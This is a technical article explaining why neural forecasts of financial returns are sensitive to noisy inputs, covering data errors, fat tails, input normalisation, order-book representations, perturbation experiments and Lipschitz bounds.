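# Stability of neural financial forecasting models under noisy market inputs

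## Market data, neural forecasts and three meanings of stability

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer tunes until the function fits a set of examples. Banks, investment funds and academic researchers train these networks on market data to forecast how prices will move. The target is usually a return, the percentage change in an asset's price over a stated period such as a day or a month. Some networks forecast only the direction of the price, and others forecast its volatility, the typical size of its returns, whether positive or negative.

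Most daily price movement is unpredictable, and market data feeds contain some measurement error. Two sets of inputs that differ trivially and carry the same information about the company and the economy can still lead the same network to different forecasts, sometimes with opposite signs. A forecast is stable to the extent that such small differences do not change it. People use "stability" for at least three different properties, and each is hard to achieve in finance mostly because of the data.

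### Inputs, targets and training

The simplest input is a price history, such as a share's last 20 daily returns, often with each day's trading volume. Networks that forecast seconds or minutes ahead typically use the order book, the list of outstanding buy and sell orders at each price, which can change many times a second. Over horizons of a month or more, company figures matter more. Peng and Wang (2026), in *Residual Learning in Empirical Asset Pricing*, gave their networks 153 characteristics of each company and eight economy-wide series, such as the Treasury-bill rate, for about 5,000 US stocks a month between 1963 and 2023. For text such as news, a language model usually first converts the words into numbers that a second model can use.

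Each layer of the network forms weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function (replacing negative values with zero, for example) and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces the forecast. Training starts from random weights. The computer forecasts a batch of past returns and calculates the mean squared error, (1/N) Σ (r − f)², where r is the return that followed and f is the forecast. It then calculates how the error would change with each weight and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Peng and Wang used batches of 10,000 observations and at most 100 passes through the data, and they repeated the training every January with another year of data added. Because the random starting weights affect the outcome, they trained each network ten times, using a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in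 training) each time, and averaged the ten forecasts.

### Small errors in recorded data

At any moment, dealers will buy a share at one price and sell it at a higher one, say $99.98 and $100.02. As sellers and buyers arrive in random order, the last recorded price jumps between the two, and each jump is a return of about 0.04% even though nothing has happened to the company.

These jumps also make successive price changes negatively correlated. If the true value m stays constant, the recorded price is m + c·q, where c is half the gap and q is +1 or −1 at random. Each price change then has a variance of 2c² and a covariance of −c² with the next change, so successive changes have a correlation of −0.5. A network trained on trade-by-trade returns can learn this reversal and forecast it quite well, but a trader who has to buy at the higher price and sell at the lower one cannot profit from it.

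Other errors come from timing. A thinly traded share may last trade at two in the afternoon, so its "closing" price leaves out whatever investors learned later, which is only reflected in the next day's first trade. Prices can also differ between data vendors. One may record the closing auction price and another the last trade on any exchange, and they may adjust old prices for dividends and share splits by different rules.

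Governments revise economic statistics and companies restate their accounts. If a database overwrites the first figure with the corrected one, a network trains on numbers that nobody had at the time. Peng and Wang guard against part of this problem by using only values already public at the end of the month before the return they forecast. The problem is common enough that *Forecasting*, an encyclopedic review of the field by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), has a section on data subject to revision.

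An error of a few hundredths of a percent is better compared with the size of the forecast than with a daily price move of 1%, which makes it look negligible.

### How little of a return is predictable

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of return forecasts by out-of-sample R², the share of variation in new data that a forecast explains. Its formula is

R² = 1 − Σ(r − f)² / Σ(r − b)²

where b is the forecast of a simple benchmark. A common choice for returns is the no-change forecast, which is that the price will stay where it is, so b = 0. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) includes it under its other common name, the random walk. Other studies set b to the average of past returns instead, and a model can beat one of these benchmarks while losing to the other. An R² of 1 means perfect forecasts, an R² of 0 means the model did no better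 than the benchmark, and a negative R² means it did worse.

The usual reference point is Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020), who compared machine-learning methods on monthly returns of individual US stocks. Their best network had three hidden layers and an R² of 0.40%. Six years later, Peng and Wang tested networks of up to twenty layers on returns from 1987 to 2023, and their group averages ranged from 0.09% to 0.33%. These figures are somewhat inflated because, before calculating R², Peng and Wang dropped the most extreme 5% of each month's forecasts and rescaled the rest by a factor fitted to the test returns, which no investor could have known in advance. The two studies are not strictly comparable, but nothing in them suggests that much deeper networks have made stock returns much more predictable. *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) treats an R² below 1% as the general rule for stocks.

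Daily returns are even harder to forecast. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025) used daily data from 94 countries and regions. On US stocks, a strong conventional benchmark built from decision trees had an R² between −0.25% and −0.03% and predicted the direction correctly about 51% of the time.

A low R² puts a tight limit on how far sensible forecasts can spread. Call a forecast well calibrated if the returns that follow a forecast of 0.1% average 0.1%, and likewise for every other value. The return is then the forecast plus an error uncorrelated with it, so the variance of the return is the sum of the two variances. R² is the forecast's share of that sum (taking the average return as roughly zero), which gives

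standard deviation of forecast = √R² × standard deviation of return.

With an R² of 0.5% and daily moves of 1%, the forecasts have a standard deviation of √0.005 × 1%, or about 0.07%. If they are normally distributed around zero, adding 0.05 percentage points to every forecast reverses the sign of about a quarter of them. The 0.04% jump between buying and selling prices is similar in size. The effect of such a jump on the forecast depends on the network's input sensitivity, which is how far the forecast moves per unit of change in the inputs.

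Many real forecasts vary more than this formula allows, which can make R² negative. Multiplying every value of a well-calibrated forecast with an R² of 0.5% by k changes the R² to (2k − k²) × 0.5%. At k = 3, the R² is −1.5%, although the sign of each forecast and the ranking of stocks are unchanged. A forecast that contains no information about returns, and whose standard deviation is half that of the returns, has an R² of −25%.

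A forecast with a negative R² may still be useful. Rahimikia and colleagues' benchmark earned annualized returns of 42% to 47% before trading costs when used each day to buy the highest-ranked stocks and short the lowest-ranked. In *Forecast-Agnostic Portfolios*, Guo and Wachter (2026) bought or sold the US market according to the level of a predictor, without converting it into a numerical forecast. They found that predictors that typically have a negative R² produced significantly positive risk-adjusted returns on average.

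A low measured R² may also understate how predictable returns are. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (Chen, Kelly and Malamud, 2025) splits a model's forecast error into noise that nobody could forecast and estimation error, which arises because the model had too little data. It derives a lower bound, L, on the estimation error as a multiple of the noise. L depends only on the inputs and grows with the number of inputs relative to the number of observations. A forecaster who knew the true relation would then have an R² of at least (measured R² + L) / (1 + L). If a model's measured R² is zero and L is 0.25, the true figure is at least 20%. The paper's estimate for monthly US market returns is close to this, whereas the best models achieve 1–2%.

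If they are right, better methods could improve forecasts a lot. Today's forecasts would still be no steadier, because a firm trades on the model it has fitted, and that model's output includes estimation error. On their account, much of that output is noise from the training data.

### Extreme returns

Market data also contain extreme values far more often than a Gaussian distribution would produce, a property known as fat tails. A common model for returns is the Student-t distribution, which is bell-shaped like the Gaussian but has a parameter, its degrees of freedom, that sets how heavy the tails are. With 3 degrees of freedom, a value more than five standard deviations from the average occurs about once in 309 draws, compared with about once in 1.7 million for a Gaussian. At 250 trading days a year, that is about once every 15 months compared with once every 7,000 years, although real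 extremes are less regular because they cluster in crises. On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%, roughly twenty times its ordinary daily standard deviation.

Researchers summarize such tails with an exponent α. For large x, the chance of a return larger than x in either direction is roughly proportional to x^(−α), so with α = 3, doubling x makes the chance about one-eighth as large. In a Student-t distribution, α equals the degrees of freedom.

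Measured tail exponents of returns are close to 3. *Estimating the tail index of Pareto-type distributions from geometric records* (2026) reports estimates between 3.1 and 3.3 for daily returns of the Dow from 1985 to 2025. For daily losses on the S&P 500, *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (2024) reports 2.69 when the fit uses the 50 largest losses and 2.85 when it uses the 500 largest. For five-minute returns, a 2001 study of stocks cited in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) found 3.10 for gains and 2.84 for losses. *Why you should also use OLS estimation of tail exponents* (2024) notes that the pattern appears to hold for returns over anything from 15 seconds to a few days, and for large and small stocks in different countries.

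None of these numbers is precise. The 95% confidence intervals for the Dow run from 2.4 to 4.3 at their widest, and *Does the Power-Law Advantage in the Tails Outweigh the Global q-Gaussian Description?* (2026) stresses that the estimates depend on where the analyst decides the tail begins. The imprecision hardly matters here, because even with 4 degrees of freedom instead of 3, the five-standard-deviation event comes once in about 470 draws, still thousands of times more often than under a Gaussian.

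Fat tails matter for stability because training minimizes squared errors. One error of ten standard deviations adds as much to the total as a hundred errors of one standard deviation, so a handful of days can strongly affect the final weights. Fat tails also weaken the support for Chen and colleagues' proof, which assumes noise with a finite fourth moment (the average of its fourth power). A variable with a tail exponent of 4 or less does not have one. The assumption may still hold, because their bound concerns monthly returns and most of these exponents come from daily or more frequent data, but the 20% figure deserves some caution.

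### Three meanings of stability

A forecast can be written as f(x; w), where x is the inputs and w is the trained weights. The forecast is stable under changed inputs if f(x + d; w) stays close to f(x; w) with w held fixed, where d is an input perturbation, a small random or deliberate change to the inputs. If switching to another data vendor turns a forecast of +0.03% into −0.02%, the model is unstable in this sense.

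A model is stable under retraining if its forecasts from the same inputs change little when its weights change. To test this, researchers train the model again in the same way, with another random seed or a slightly different sample, and compare the two forecasts for the same stock on the same day. Peng and Wang averaged ten networks so that their results would not depend on one lucky seed.

Stability over time concerns changes in the market itself. A relation that held in the training data can weaken or reverse when investors copy a profitable strategy until it stops working, when regulations change, or when a crisis arrives. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) tests an adaptive method on monthly returns of 17 industry portfolios, which are easier to forecast than single stocks because company-specific noise partly averages out. Measured against the average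 of past returns, the method's R² was 4.1% over the whole test period, 11.5% in the 2001 recession and −1.9% in the recession around the Gulf War. The Gulf War figure is weak evidence that a relation had broken down, because it covers only five months and turns positive when the benchmark is the no-change forecast.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. Ordinary linear regression uses no random seed, so refitting it to the same sample always gives the same coefficients, but a large coefficient on a noisy input can still make its forecasts change sharply. A neural network may barely react to small input errors but give quite different forecasts when trained with another seed. A model that is stable in both these ways can keep producing smooth, reproducible forecasts long after the market relationship it learned has disappeared.

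Accuracy is separate from all three kinds of stability. The no-change forecast ignores its inputs, needs no training and is the same in every decade, so it is perfectly stable, but it gives an investor no reason to prefer one stock to another. In Peng and Wang's tests, some of the deeper networks without shortcut connections collapsed during training and likewise gave every stock the same forecast, so the stocks could not be ranked to form a portfolio. Such a forecast can still have a lower squared error than one that varies across stocks. When the no-change forecast also serves as the benchmark, its R² is exactly zero, which is higher than that of the tree-based benchmark that Rahimikia and colleagues found so profitable before costs.

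A useful forecast therefore has to change when its inputs change. With an R² of 0.5% and daily moves of 1%, a well-calibrated model's forecasts have a spread of 0.07%. A method that reduced this spread to 0.02% would discard most of the signal along with the noise.

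## How raw market data become model inputs

A share's daily volume may be ten million while its return is 0.01, and neural networks train poorly on raw inputs that differ this much in size. In *Extended Deep Adaptive Input Normalization for Preprocessing Time Series Data*, September, Goldmann and colleagues (2023) found that a network given unscaled inputs did no better than random guessing. The inputs came from FI-2010, a public set of order-book data for five Finnish companies over ten trading days in June 2010.

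Software converts the raw data x into prepared inputs g(x), and the network computes its forecast f from those inputs. The forecast's sensitivity to the raw data is roughly how much g(x) changes per unit change in x, multiplied by how much f changes per unit change in g(x). If the preparation turns a small change in the data into a large change in the inputs, even a fairly smooth network can produce an unstable forecast.

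### Standardisation

The most common preparation is standardisation,

z = (x − μ) / σ

where μ is the average of an input and σ its standard deviation. In the simplest version, μ and σ come from the training data and never change. If μ is 0 and σ is 1%, a 10% return enters the network as 10. That is a very large input, but every other day's return keeps its value.

Fixed statistics go out of date. If a share traded around $50 during training and now trades at $200, the network receives price inputs unlike those in its training data. *Deep Adaptive Input Normalization for Time Series Forecasting* (2019) and *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (2026) both give this as a reason to use more recent statistics. Rolling standardisation calculates μ and σ from the window, which is the stretch of recent data given to the network, or from another recent period.

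The drawback is that one value can now alter all the others. Take a window of 20 daily returns, ten of +1% and ten of −1%, so that σ is 1%. Now suppose that one of the gains was 10% instead. Treating the average return as zero,

σ = √((19 × 1² + 10²) / 20) = √5.95 ≈ 2.4%

The other 19 returns are unchanged, but each enters the network at about 41% of its former size. Subtracting the window's actual average, now 0.45%, also makes the inputs lopsided, with an ordinary gain entering as 0.23 and an ordinary loss as −0.60. The 10% day enters as only 4.0. No value in a 20-day window can exceed √19, or about 4.4, under this formula, so a 20% day and a 50% day enter as almost the same number, though the 50% day shrinks the other inputs further.

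The shock drops out of the window twenty trading days after it occurs. The scaled values of the 19 returns shared with the previous day's window then become about 2.4 times as large, though nothing has happened in the market. If the forecast is roughly proportional to the inputs, a forecast of 0.03% rises to 0.07%.

Some methods partly undo the effect of input scaling at the output. Reversible instance normalisation standardises each input window x by its own mean μ and standard deviation σ, giving z = (x − μ)/σ, then converts the network's output y back to σy + μ. If the network is linear, with output w·z + b, the final forecast is w·(x − μ) + σb + μ, so σ remains only in the term σb. In a nonlinear network, σ usually cancels only partly. The conversion does not apply to a network that forecasts only "up" or "down", because its output is not a value on the original scale.

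Outliers can still make forecasts much less accurate. In *Noise or Signal?*, Fu and Yang (2025) added reversible normalisation to a linear model of electricity use, and the mean squared error of its 96-step forecasts rose from 13.3 to 104. The error fell to 12.9 when they replaced the mean with the median, and σ with 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their median. In the 20-day example, the 10% return does not change the median or the MAD, so the other 19 inputs do not change either.

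The median absolute deviation (MAD) is zero whenever more than half the values in a window are identical, which is common for thinly traded shares and for returns over a few seconds. Dividing by a number close to zero produces enormous inputs. Normalising with the median and MAD, which resist outliers, also did little to improve Fu and Yang's exchange-rate forecasts. At the longest horizon, 720 steps, the error was 0.80, compared with 0.84 using the mean and standard deviation and 0.35 with no normalisation.

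Another option is a longer window, which reduces the effect of a single extreme value. *StochLOB* (Abolghasemi, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2026) standardised order-book data from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase over the latest 2,000 ten-second intervals, about five and a half hours. In a window that long, one value ten standard deviations from the mean raises σ by only about 2%. But most of the paper's inputs measured order flow, the net change in buying and selling interest in the book, and it estimated the tail exponent of order flow at 1.62. A distribution with a tail exponent below 2 has no finite variance, so one burst of orders can dominate σ however long the window is.

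Scaling statistics can also change just once a day. *Exploring Microstructural Dynamics in Cryptocurrency Limit Order Books* (2025) mentions earlier work that scaled each day's order-book data by the previous day's statistics to avoid using future information. With this method, a shock on Monday shrinks all of Tuesday's inputs but doesn't affect Monday's other inputs or any of Wednesday's.

### Clipping and ranking

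Clipping replaces any value beyond a limit k with the limit itself:

c(x) = max(−k, min(k, x))

Beyond the limit, the sensitivity is zero. If k is 3%, a typing error that turns a 10% return into 100% has no effect, because both are clipped to the same value. September and colleagues used a smooth version, μ + β·tanh((x − μ)/β). The limit β and the strength of the clipping are learned during training. With μ = 0, β = 3% and full clipping, a 1% return becomes 0.96% and a 10% return becomes 2.99%.

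The effect of clipping depends on whether it happens before or after σ is calculated. Clipping the 20 returns at 3% beforehand keeps σ at 1.18%, and the ordinary returns keep about 85% of their size. Clipping the standardised values at 3 afterwards reduces the shock from 4.0 to 3 but doesn't restore the other inputs, which have already been shrunk by the larger σ.

The main objection to clipping is that extreme values may be informative. Fu and Yang point out that a sudden spike may be the first sign of a more volatile period. Some results from Abolghasemi and colleagues also support the objection. They scored bitcoin price forecasts by macro-F1, which combines precision (the share of predictions of a class that were right) and recall (the share of actual cases of that class that were predicted), then averages the result over all classes. At a horizon of 1,000 seconds, a linear model scored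 0.57 over the whole test period and 0.63 in the tenth of windows with the most variable inputs. This is only suggestive, because those windows probably also contain a different mix of outcomes.

Ranking discards sizes altogether. If a value has rank r among N values, counting from the smallest, its input is

u = 2(r − 1) / (N − 1) − 1

which runs from −1 to 1. Gu, Kelly and Xiu prepared company characteristics this way, ranking all stocks against each other every month. If one of 5,000 companies reports an absurd figure, its own input goes to 1 or −1, and no other company's input moves by more than 0.0004.

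Ranks are much less stable where values are close together. If a characteristic is normally distributed across 5,000 companies, an error of 0.01 standard deviations moves a company near the middle past about 20 others. The same error usually doesn't change the rank of a company three standard deviations from the mean. The effect is worse in a short window. If the ten gains in the 20-day example all lie between 0.99% and 1.01%, a difference of 0.02 percentage points between two data vendors could move one of them from rank 11 to rank 20, and its input from 0.05 to 1.

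The table compares the methods on the example window. Before the shock, every standardising method except the median and MAD converted an ordinary gain to 1 and an ordinary loss to −1. The median and MAD converted them to 0.67 and −0.67, and ranking, which gives tied returns their average rank, converted them to 0.53 and −0.53.

| Preparation | Ordinary gain after the shock | Ordinary loss after the shock | The 10% day |
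|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed μ and σ | 1.00 | −1.00 | 10.0 |
| Rolling μ and σ | 0.23 | −0.60 | 4.0 |
| Rolling median and MAD | 0.67 | −0.67 | 6.7 |
| Clip at 3%, then rolling μ and σ | 0.76 | −0.93 | 2.5 |
| Ranking within the window | 0.47 | −0.53 | 1.0 |

September and colleagues' results favour ranking over clipping for accuracy, at least for order books. They measured forecasts of price direction on FI-2010 by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. Fixed standardisation scored 0.28, and clipping the data beforehand raised this only to 0.29, well within the margin of error. A method close to ranking scored 0.36. It converts each value to its percentile in the training data and then to the matching value of a normal distribution.

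### Learned normalisation

Instead of choosing a formula in advance, researchers can let training adjust it. Bilinear input normalisation is the best-known example for order books. Tran, Kanniainen and colleagues (2021), in *Bilinear Input Normalization for Neural Networks in Financial Forecasting*, start from a table of inputs with one row per series and one column per moment. They standardise each value twice, once against the rest of its row and once against the rest of its column:

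a = γ₁ × (x − row mean) / (row standard deviation) + β₁

b = γ₂ × (x − column mean) / (column standard deviation) + β₂

The network receives λ₁a + λ₂b. Training sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂ and the values of γ and β, which differ by row in the first formula and by column in the second.

After training, these numbers are constants, but the means and standard deviations still come from each new window. The layer therefore responds to an extreme value much as rolling standardisation does, but both across time and across series. In a table of 20 series over 20 days, one extreme value changes 38 other inputs, which are the same series on the other 19 days and the other 19 series on the same day. If all the series have a similar scale, the affected term in each input shrinks to about 41% of its size, as before. To avoid this in one direction, training would have to set λ₁ or λ₂ to zero, which gives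 up that half of the method. September and colleagues note that such layers were not designed for outliers, so they put their own smooth clipping step before the scaling.

Tran and colleagues tested the bilinear layer on undisturbed data, using about 13 million order events for Amazon and Google shares from 2015. Forecasting ten events ahead, one of their networks had a macro-F1 of 0.43 with ordinary standardisation and 0.64 with the layer. Much of that gain may have come from using up-to-date statistics. In Abolghasemi and colleagues' 2026 tests, where all inputs were already standardised over a rolling period, a network with the layer scored slightly below a linear model at a horizon of 100 seconds (0.666 against 0.671).

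### How one small order can move a whole book

All the methods so far start from a table in which each position has a fixed meaning, such as "yesterday's return". The usual layout of an order book breaks this assumption because it skips prices that have no orders. Most datasets list the best sell price and the number of shares offered at that price, then the next price at which anyone is selling, and so on, with a similar list for buyers.

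Suppose the best buy price is $99.98, prices move in steps of one cent, and the network takes four levels of sell orders as input. Someone then offers one share for sale at $100.03, where there were no orders before.

| Slot | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 shares at $100.02 | 300 shares at $100.02 |
| 2 | 500 shares at $100.04 | 1 share at $100.03 |
| 3 | 200 shares at $100.05 | 500 shares at $100.04 |
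| 4 | 900 shares at $100.08 | 200 shares at $100.05 |

Every level behind the new order moves down one slot, and the 900 shares at $100.08 are no longer included. The best prices stay the same, so the midpoint between them, called the mid-price, does too. The one-share order changes the volume slots by a total of 499 + 300 + 700 = 1,499 shares in absolute terms.

Standardisation can make the jump look even larger. If slot 2 usually holds about 500 shares, with a standard deviation of 100, its input falls from 0 to about −5. Standardising each slot separately can also change the order of the prices, as Zhong, Lin and Yang (2025) found in *Representation Learning of Limit Order Book*, using data on five Chinese stocks. Suppose the price in slot 1 has averaged $100.00 and the price in slot 2 has averaged $100.02, each with a standard deviation of $0.50. Current prices of $100.02 and $100.03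 then become 0.04 and 0.02, so the higher price has the lower input. Zhong and colleagues propose using one mean and standard deviation for all the prices in a snapshot, and another pair for all the volumes. This preserves the order of the prices, but the levels still change slots, and one huge order shrinks the standardised differences between all the other volumes.

Small orders of this kind are common. *Exploring Microstructural Dynamics in Cryptocurrency Limit Order Books* describes "flickering orders", which carry little information and which market makers (firms that continuously offer to buy and sell) submit and cancel in rapid succession. In a list of price levels, a flickering order at an otherwise empty price moves the levels after it down one slot when it arrives and back up when it is cancelled.

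### The 2021 experiments

Two papers by a team at J.P. Morgan measured how this affects forecasts. The first, *How Robust are Limit Order Book Representations under Data Perturbation?* (Wu, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2021), trained four models on undisturbed FI-2010 data. Each model took as input the ten latest snapshots of the order book, with ten levels of buy orders and ten of sell orders. It forecast whether the average mid-price over the next 50 events would be more than 0.2% higher, more than 0.2% lower, or in between ("stationary").

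For the test, the team placed orders of the minimum size at empty prices behind the best ones, first on the sell side, then on the buy side, then on both. These orders didn't change the mid-price, so the correct answers stayed the same.

The simplest model was logistic regression, a linear method. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) was a plain network with two hidden layers, and the LSTM was a small network that processes the snapshots in sequence. DeepLOB, the most complex model, first applies convolutional filters, which detect the same local patterns at every position in the input. It then passes the result to an LSTM. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent.

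| Model | No added orders | Sell side | Buy side | Both sides | Loss, both sides (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 52.9 | 49.7 | 51.5 | 49.3 | 3.6 |
| MLP | 61.1 | 55.5 | 56.5 | 51.0 | 10.1 |
| LSTM | 70.4 | 63.6 | 63.0 | 57.9 | 12.5 |
| DeepLOB | 77.2 | 68.0 | 63.2 | 47.5 | 29.7 |

DeepLOB went from best to worst. With orders on both sides, it classified almost every case as stationary, so its final accuracy of 47.5% mostly reflects the 47% of test cases that were stationary. Logistic regression had classified most cases as stationary from the start, and it lost little accuracy largely because it made little use of its inputs.

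The second paper, *Towards Robust Representations of Limit Orders Books for Deep Learning Models* (Wu, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2021), ran the test with five random seeds and averaged the results. The linear model lost 3.6 percentage points, the MLP 9.9, the LSTM 13.0 and DeepLOB 26.0, from 77.3% to 51.4%. The "30%" loss for DeepLOB therefore comes from the first paper and the "over 25%" loss from the second, and both are in percentage points. The second paper's text also repeats the first paper's figure of 47.5%, which doesn't match the second paper's table.

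The second paper also tried two other layouts. One is a grid with a position for every price within 20 steps of the mid-price, including prices with no orders. Each position holds the number of shares at that price, positive for sell orders and negative for buy orders. In the small book above, the one-share order changes a single position from 0 to 1. The other layout is cumulative, so each position holds the total number of shares between the mid-price and that price.

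With either the grid or the cumulative layout, adding orders on both sides of the book lowered no model's accuracy by more than 0.01 points. Accuracy on undisturbed data also improved. The LSTM's accuracy rose from 70.7% with the list of levels to 75.2% with the grid and 77.5% with the cumulative layout, slightly above DeepLOB's.

This is strong evidence against the list of levels, with some reservations. The team did not run DeepLOB on the new layouts because its filters fit only the old one, so it is unclear how much of DeepLOB's collapse was due to the layout and how much to the network. They instead used a different convolutional network, which reached 78.8% with the cumulative layout and was just as steady as the others. The test was also severe, because it filled empty prices throughout the data, whereas ordinary flickering would fill only a few at a time.

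The test also favours the grid, because none of the added orders moved the mid-price. If someone offers one share at $100.00 in the small book, the mid-price falls from $100.00 to $99.99, the grid recentres, and every queue of sell orders shifts by one position. The absolute changes on the sell side add up to about 3,400 shares in the grid and 1,900 in the cumulative layout, compared with 1,499 in the list of levels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that small price changes can alter the grid a great deal, and introduced the cumulative version to reduce this effect.

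### Order-book layouts in 2025 and 2026

These percentages come from small networks from 2021 and data from 2010. Several newer models avoid the slot problem by design. *Probabilistic Limit Order Book Forecasting with Conditional Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a grid centred on the mid-price, with zeros at empty prices, much like the first of the two 2021 layouts.

Other models take a sequence of order book events as input instead of snapshots of the book. *UQ-LOB* (Edward Manoharan, Baltakys and colleagues, 2026) describes each new order, cancellation or trade by its type, size and distance from the best price on the opposite side. A small order behind the best prices then adds one entry to a window of 512 events without changing the descriptions of the other events, although a burst of 100 such orders would take up about a fifth of the window.

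In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet (2025) first delete orders worth less than $50, which removes the smallest disturbances completely. They then add up recent orders, weighting each by v·e^(−βt)·e^(−ηδ), where v is the order's size, t its age and δ its distance from the mid-price. The constants β and η set how quickly the weight fades with age and distance. Because the weight is proportional to size, a tiny order can add only a tiny amount to each sum.

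*FlowLOB* (2026), a generator of artificial order books, still represents the book as a list of twenty levels, but replaces prices with the gaps between levels and each volume V with log(V + 1). The logarithm reduces the relative size of very large volumes and increases that of very small ones. For example, a single share is a thousandth of a 1,000-share queue, but after the conversion its value is 0.69, a tenth of the queue's 6.9.

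Abolghasemi and colleagues also calculate order flow slot by slot. Under the usual rule, if the sell price in a slot drops from one snapshot to the next, the whole queue now in that slot counts as newly arrived. The single share offered at $100.03 lowers the price in slots 2, 3 and 4 of the small book, so the calculation records 1 + 500 + 200 = 701 shares of new selling interest. Their stress tests cannot be used to measure how often such errors change a forecast, because they use the most turbulent real windows, in which many of the large changes in order flow are genuine.

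## How a trained network passes an input change to its forecast

After preparation, a model's inputs are numbers x₁ to xₙ, most of them between about −3 and 3. An input perturbation d moves the forecast from f(x) to f(x + d). The size of this change depends on how steep f is near x and in which directions.

### The first-order rule

The gradient is the list of slopes s₁ to sₙ, where sᵢ is the change in the forecast per unit change in xᵢ when the other inputs stay the same. For a small perturbation,

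f(x + d) − f(x) ≈ s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₙdₙ

Software finds each input's slope by multiplying the weights along every path from that input to the forecast and adding the products. For example, a network might have one hidden unit, h = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), and a forecast of 0.03h − 0.02, in percent. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, the unit equals 1.5 and the forecast is 0.025%. The slope for x₁ is 2 × 0.03 = 0.06, so raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the forecast by 0.006 percentage points.

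A unit like this one, which replaces negative values with zero, is called a rectified linear unit (ReLU). A ReLU network consists of many joined linear pieces, and the rule is exact as long as a change stays within one piece. In the example, lowering x₁ by 1 switches the unit off, so the forecast falls by 0.045 points instead of the 0.06 predicted by the rule.

When many inputs change, the effect on the forecast depends on whether the changes are independent. If each input receives independent noise with standard deviation η, the forecast noise has a standard deviation of η√(s₁² + … + sₙ²), where s₁, …, sₙ are the slopes of the forecast with respect to each input. For 100 inputs with slopes of 0.01 and η = 0.1, this standard deviation is 0.01. If every input instead moves by 0.1 in the direction that raises the forecast, the forecast rises by 0.1, ten times as much. Random errors rarely all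 push the forecast in the same direction, but deliberate attacks are designed to do so, and rolling standardisation also moves many inputs together after an extreme return.

### How often the sign reverses

An investor who buys on positive forecasts and sells on negative ones cares mainly about whether a change carries the forecast across zero. Suppose the forecasts average zero and have a standard deviation, or spread, of S, and the perturbation adds independent noise with standard deviation N. If both are Gaussian, the sign-flip rate, which is the share of forecasts whose direction reverses, is

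arctan(N / S) / π

This follows from plotting each forecast, divided by S, against its noise, divided by N. The points form a round cloud, so every direction from the centre is equally likely. The forecast's sign reverses when the noise has the opposite sign and is larger in magnitude. The points where this happens lie in two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arctan(N / S), so together the wedges cover 2 arctan(N / S) of the full 2π.

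Suppose every input is disturbed by a tenth of its standard deviation. In a linear model with independent inputs, the same slopes determine both the spread of the forecasts and the noise in them, so the noise is a tenth of the spread and about 3% of the forecasts change sign. A nonlinear model can have the same spread but respond much more steeply to small input changes, because its forecasts can rise and fall several times over the range of an input. If it is five times as steep as the linear model, the noise is half the spread and about 15% of the forecasts change sign.

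The function sin(5x) behaves this way when x is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. Its typical slope is five times its spread, whereas for a straight line the two are equal. Its actual flip rate is about 13%, slightly below the formula's 15%, because its values are not Gaussian and it curves within the range of the noise.

Other departures from the assumptions have larger effects. When N is a tenth of S, the flip rate falls from 3.2% to 1.9% if the average forecast is one S above zero. It rises to 5.0% if the forecasts follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which has more values close to zero than a Gaussian with the same spread. The formula also assumes that the noise is equally large for every input, but a network's slopes vary between inputs.

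The same reasoning applies to the 0.04% jump between buying and selling prices. If a linear model's only input is yesterday's return, and the standard deviation is 1% for daily returns and 0.07% for forecasts, the model's slope is 0.07. Adding 0.04 percentage points to the input then shifts the forecast by only 0.0028 points and reverses the sign of about 1.6% of forecasts.

### The Lipschitz constant

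The gradient describes the function at one point. The Lipschitz constant is a limit for the whole function, the smallest L for which

|f(v) − f(u)| ≤ L × ‖v − u‖

for every pair of inputs u and v, where ‖v − u‖ is the straight-line distance between them. If L is 0.2, no perturbation of length 0.1 can move the forecast by more than 0.02, whatever the market is doing.

For a ReLU network, L is the slope of the steepest linear piece (*On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, 2018). That piece is hard to find because a network can have an enormous number of pieces. Computing L exactly is NP-hard even for two layers, according to *Depthwise Separable Convolutions Allow for Fast and Memory-Efficient Spectral Normalization* (2021), so no known algorithm is fast for every large network.

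An upper bound is much easier to find. The weights of each layer form a matrix W, which can lengthen the difference between two inputs by at most a certain factor, called its spectral norm or largest singular value. Common nonlinear functions such as the ReLU never lengthen the difference further. Multiplying the layers' largest stretching factors therefore gives a limit for the whole network,

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖Wₖ‖

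which *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, derives as a general result for networks of this type.

The bound is usually far too high, partly because it assumes that every layer stretches the same change as much as it can. Suppose the first layer triples x₁ and halves x₂, and the second layer adds half of the first result to three times the second result. Without the nonlinear functions, the layers' stretching factors are 3 and 3.04, so the bound is their product, 9.1. But the forecast is 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂, whose true Lipschitz constant is 2.1. The bound is too high here because the second layer gives little weight to the result that the first layer stretches most.

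The nonlinear functions widen the gap. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the product doesn't take into account that these functions' slopes lie between 0 and 1. A ReLU that is off has zero slope and blocks every path through it. The network may also be steepest where no real data fall, so *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) also measures slopes at and around the data to get a lower bound.

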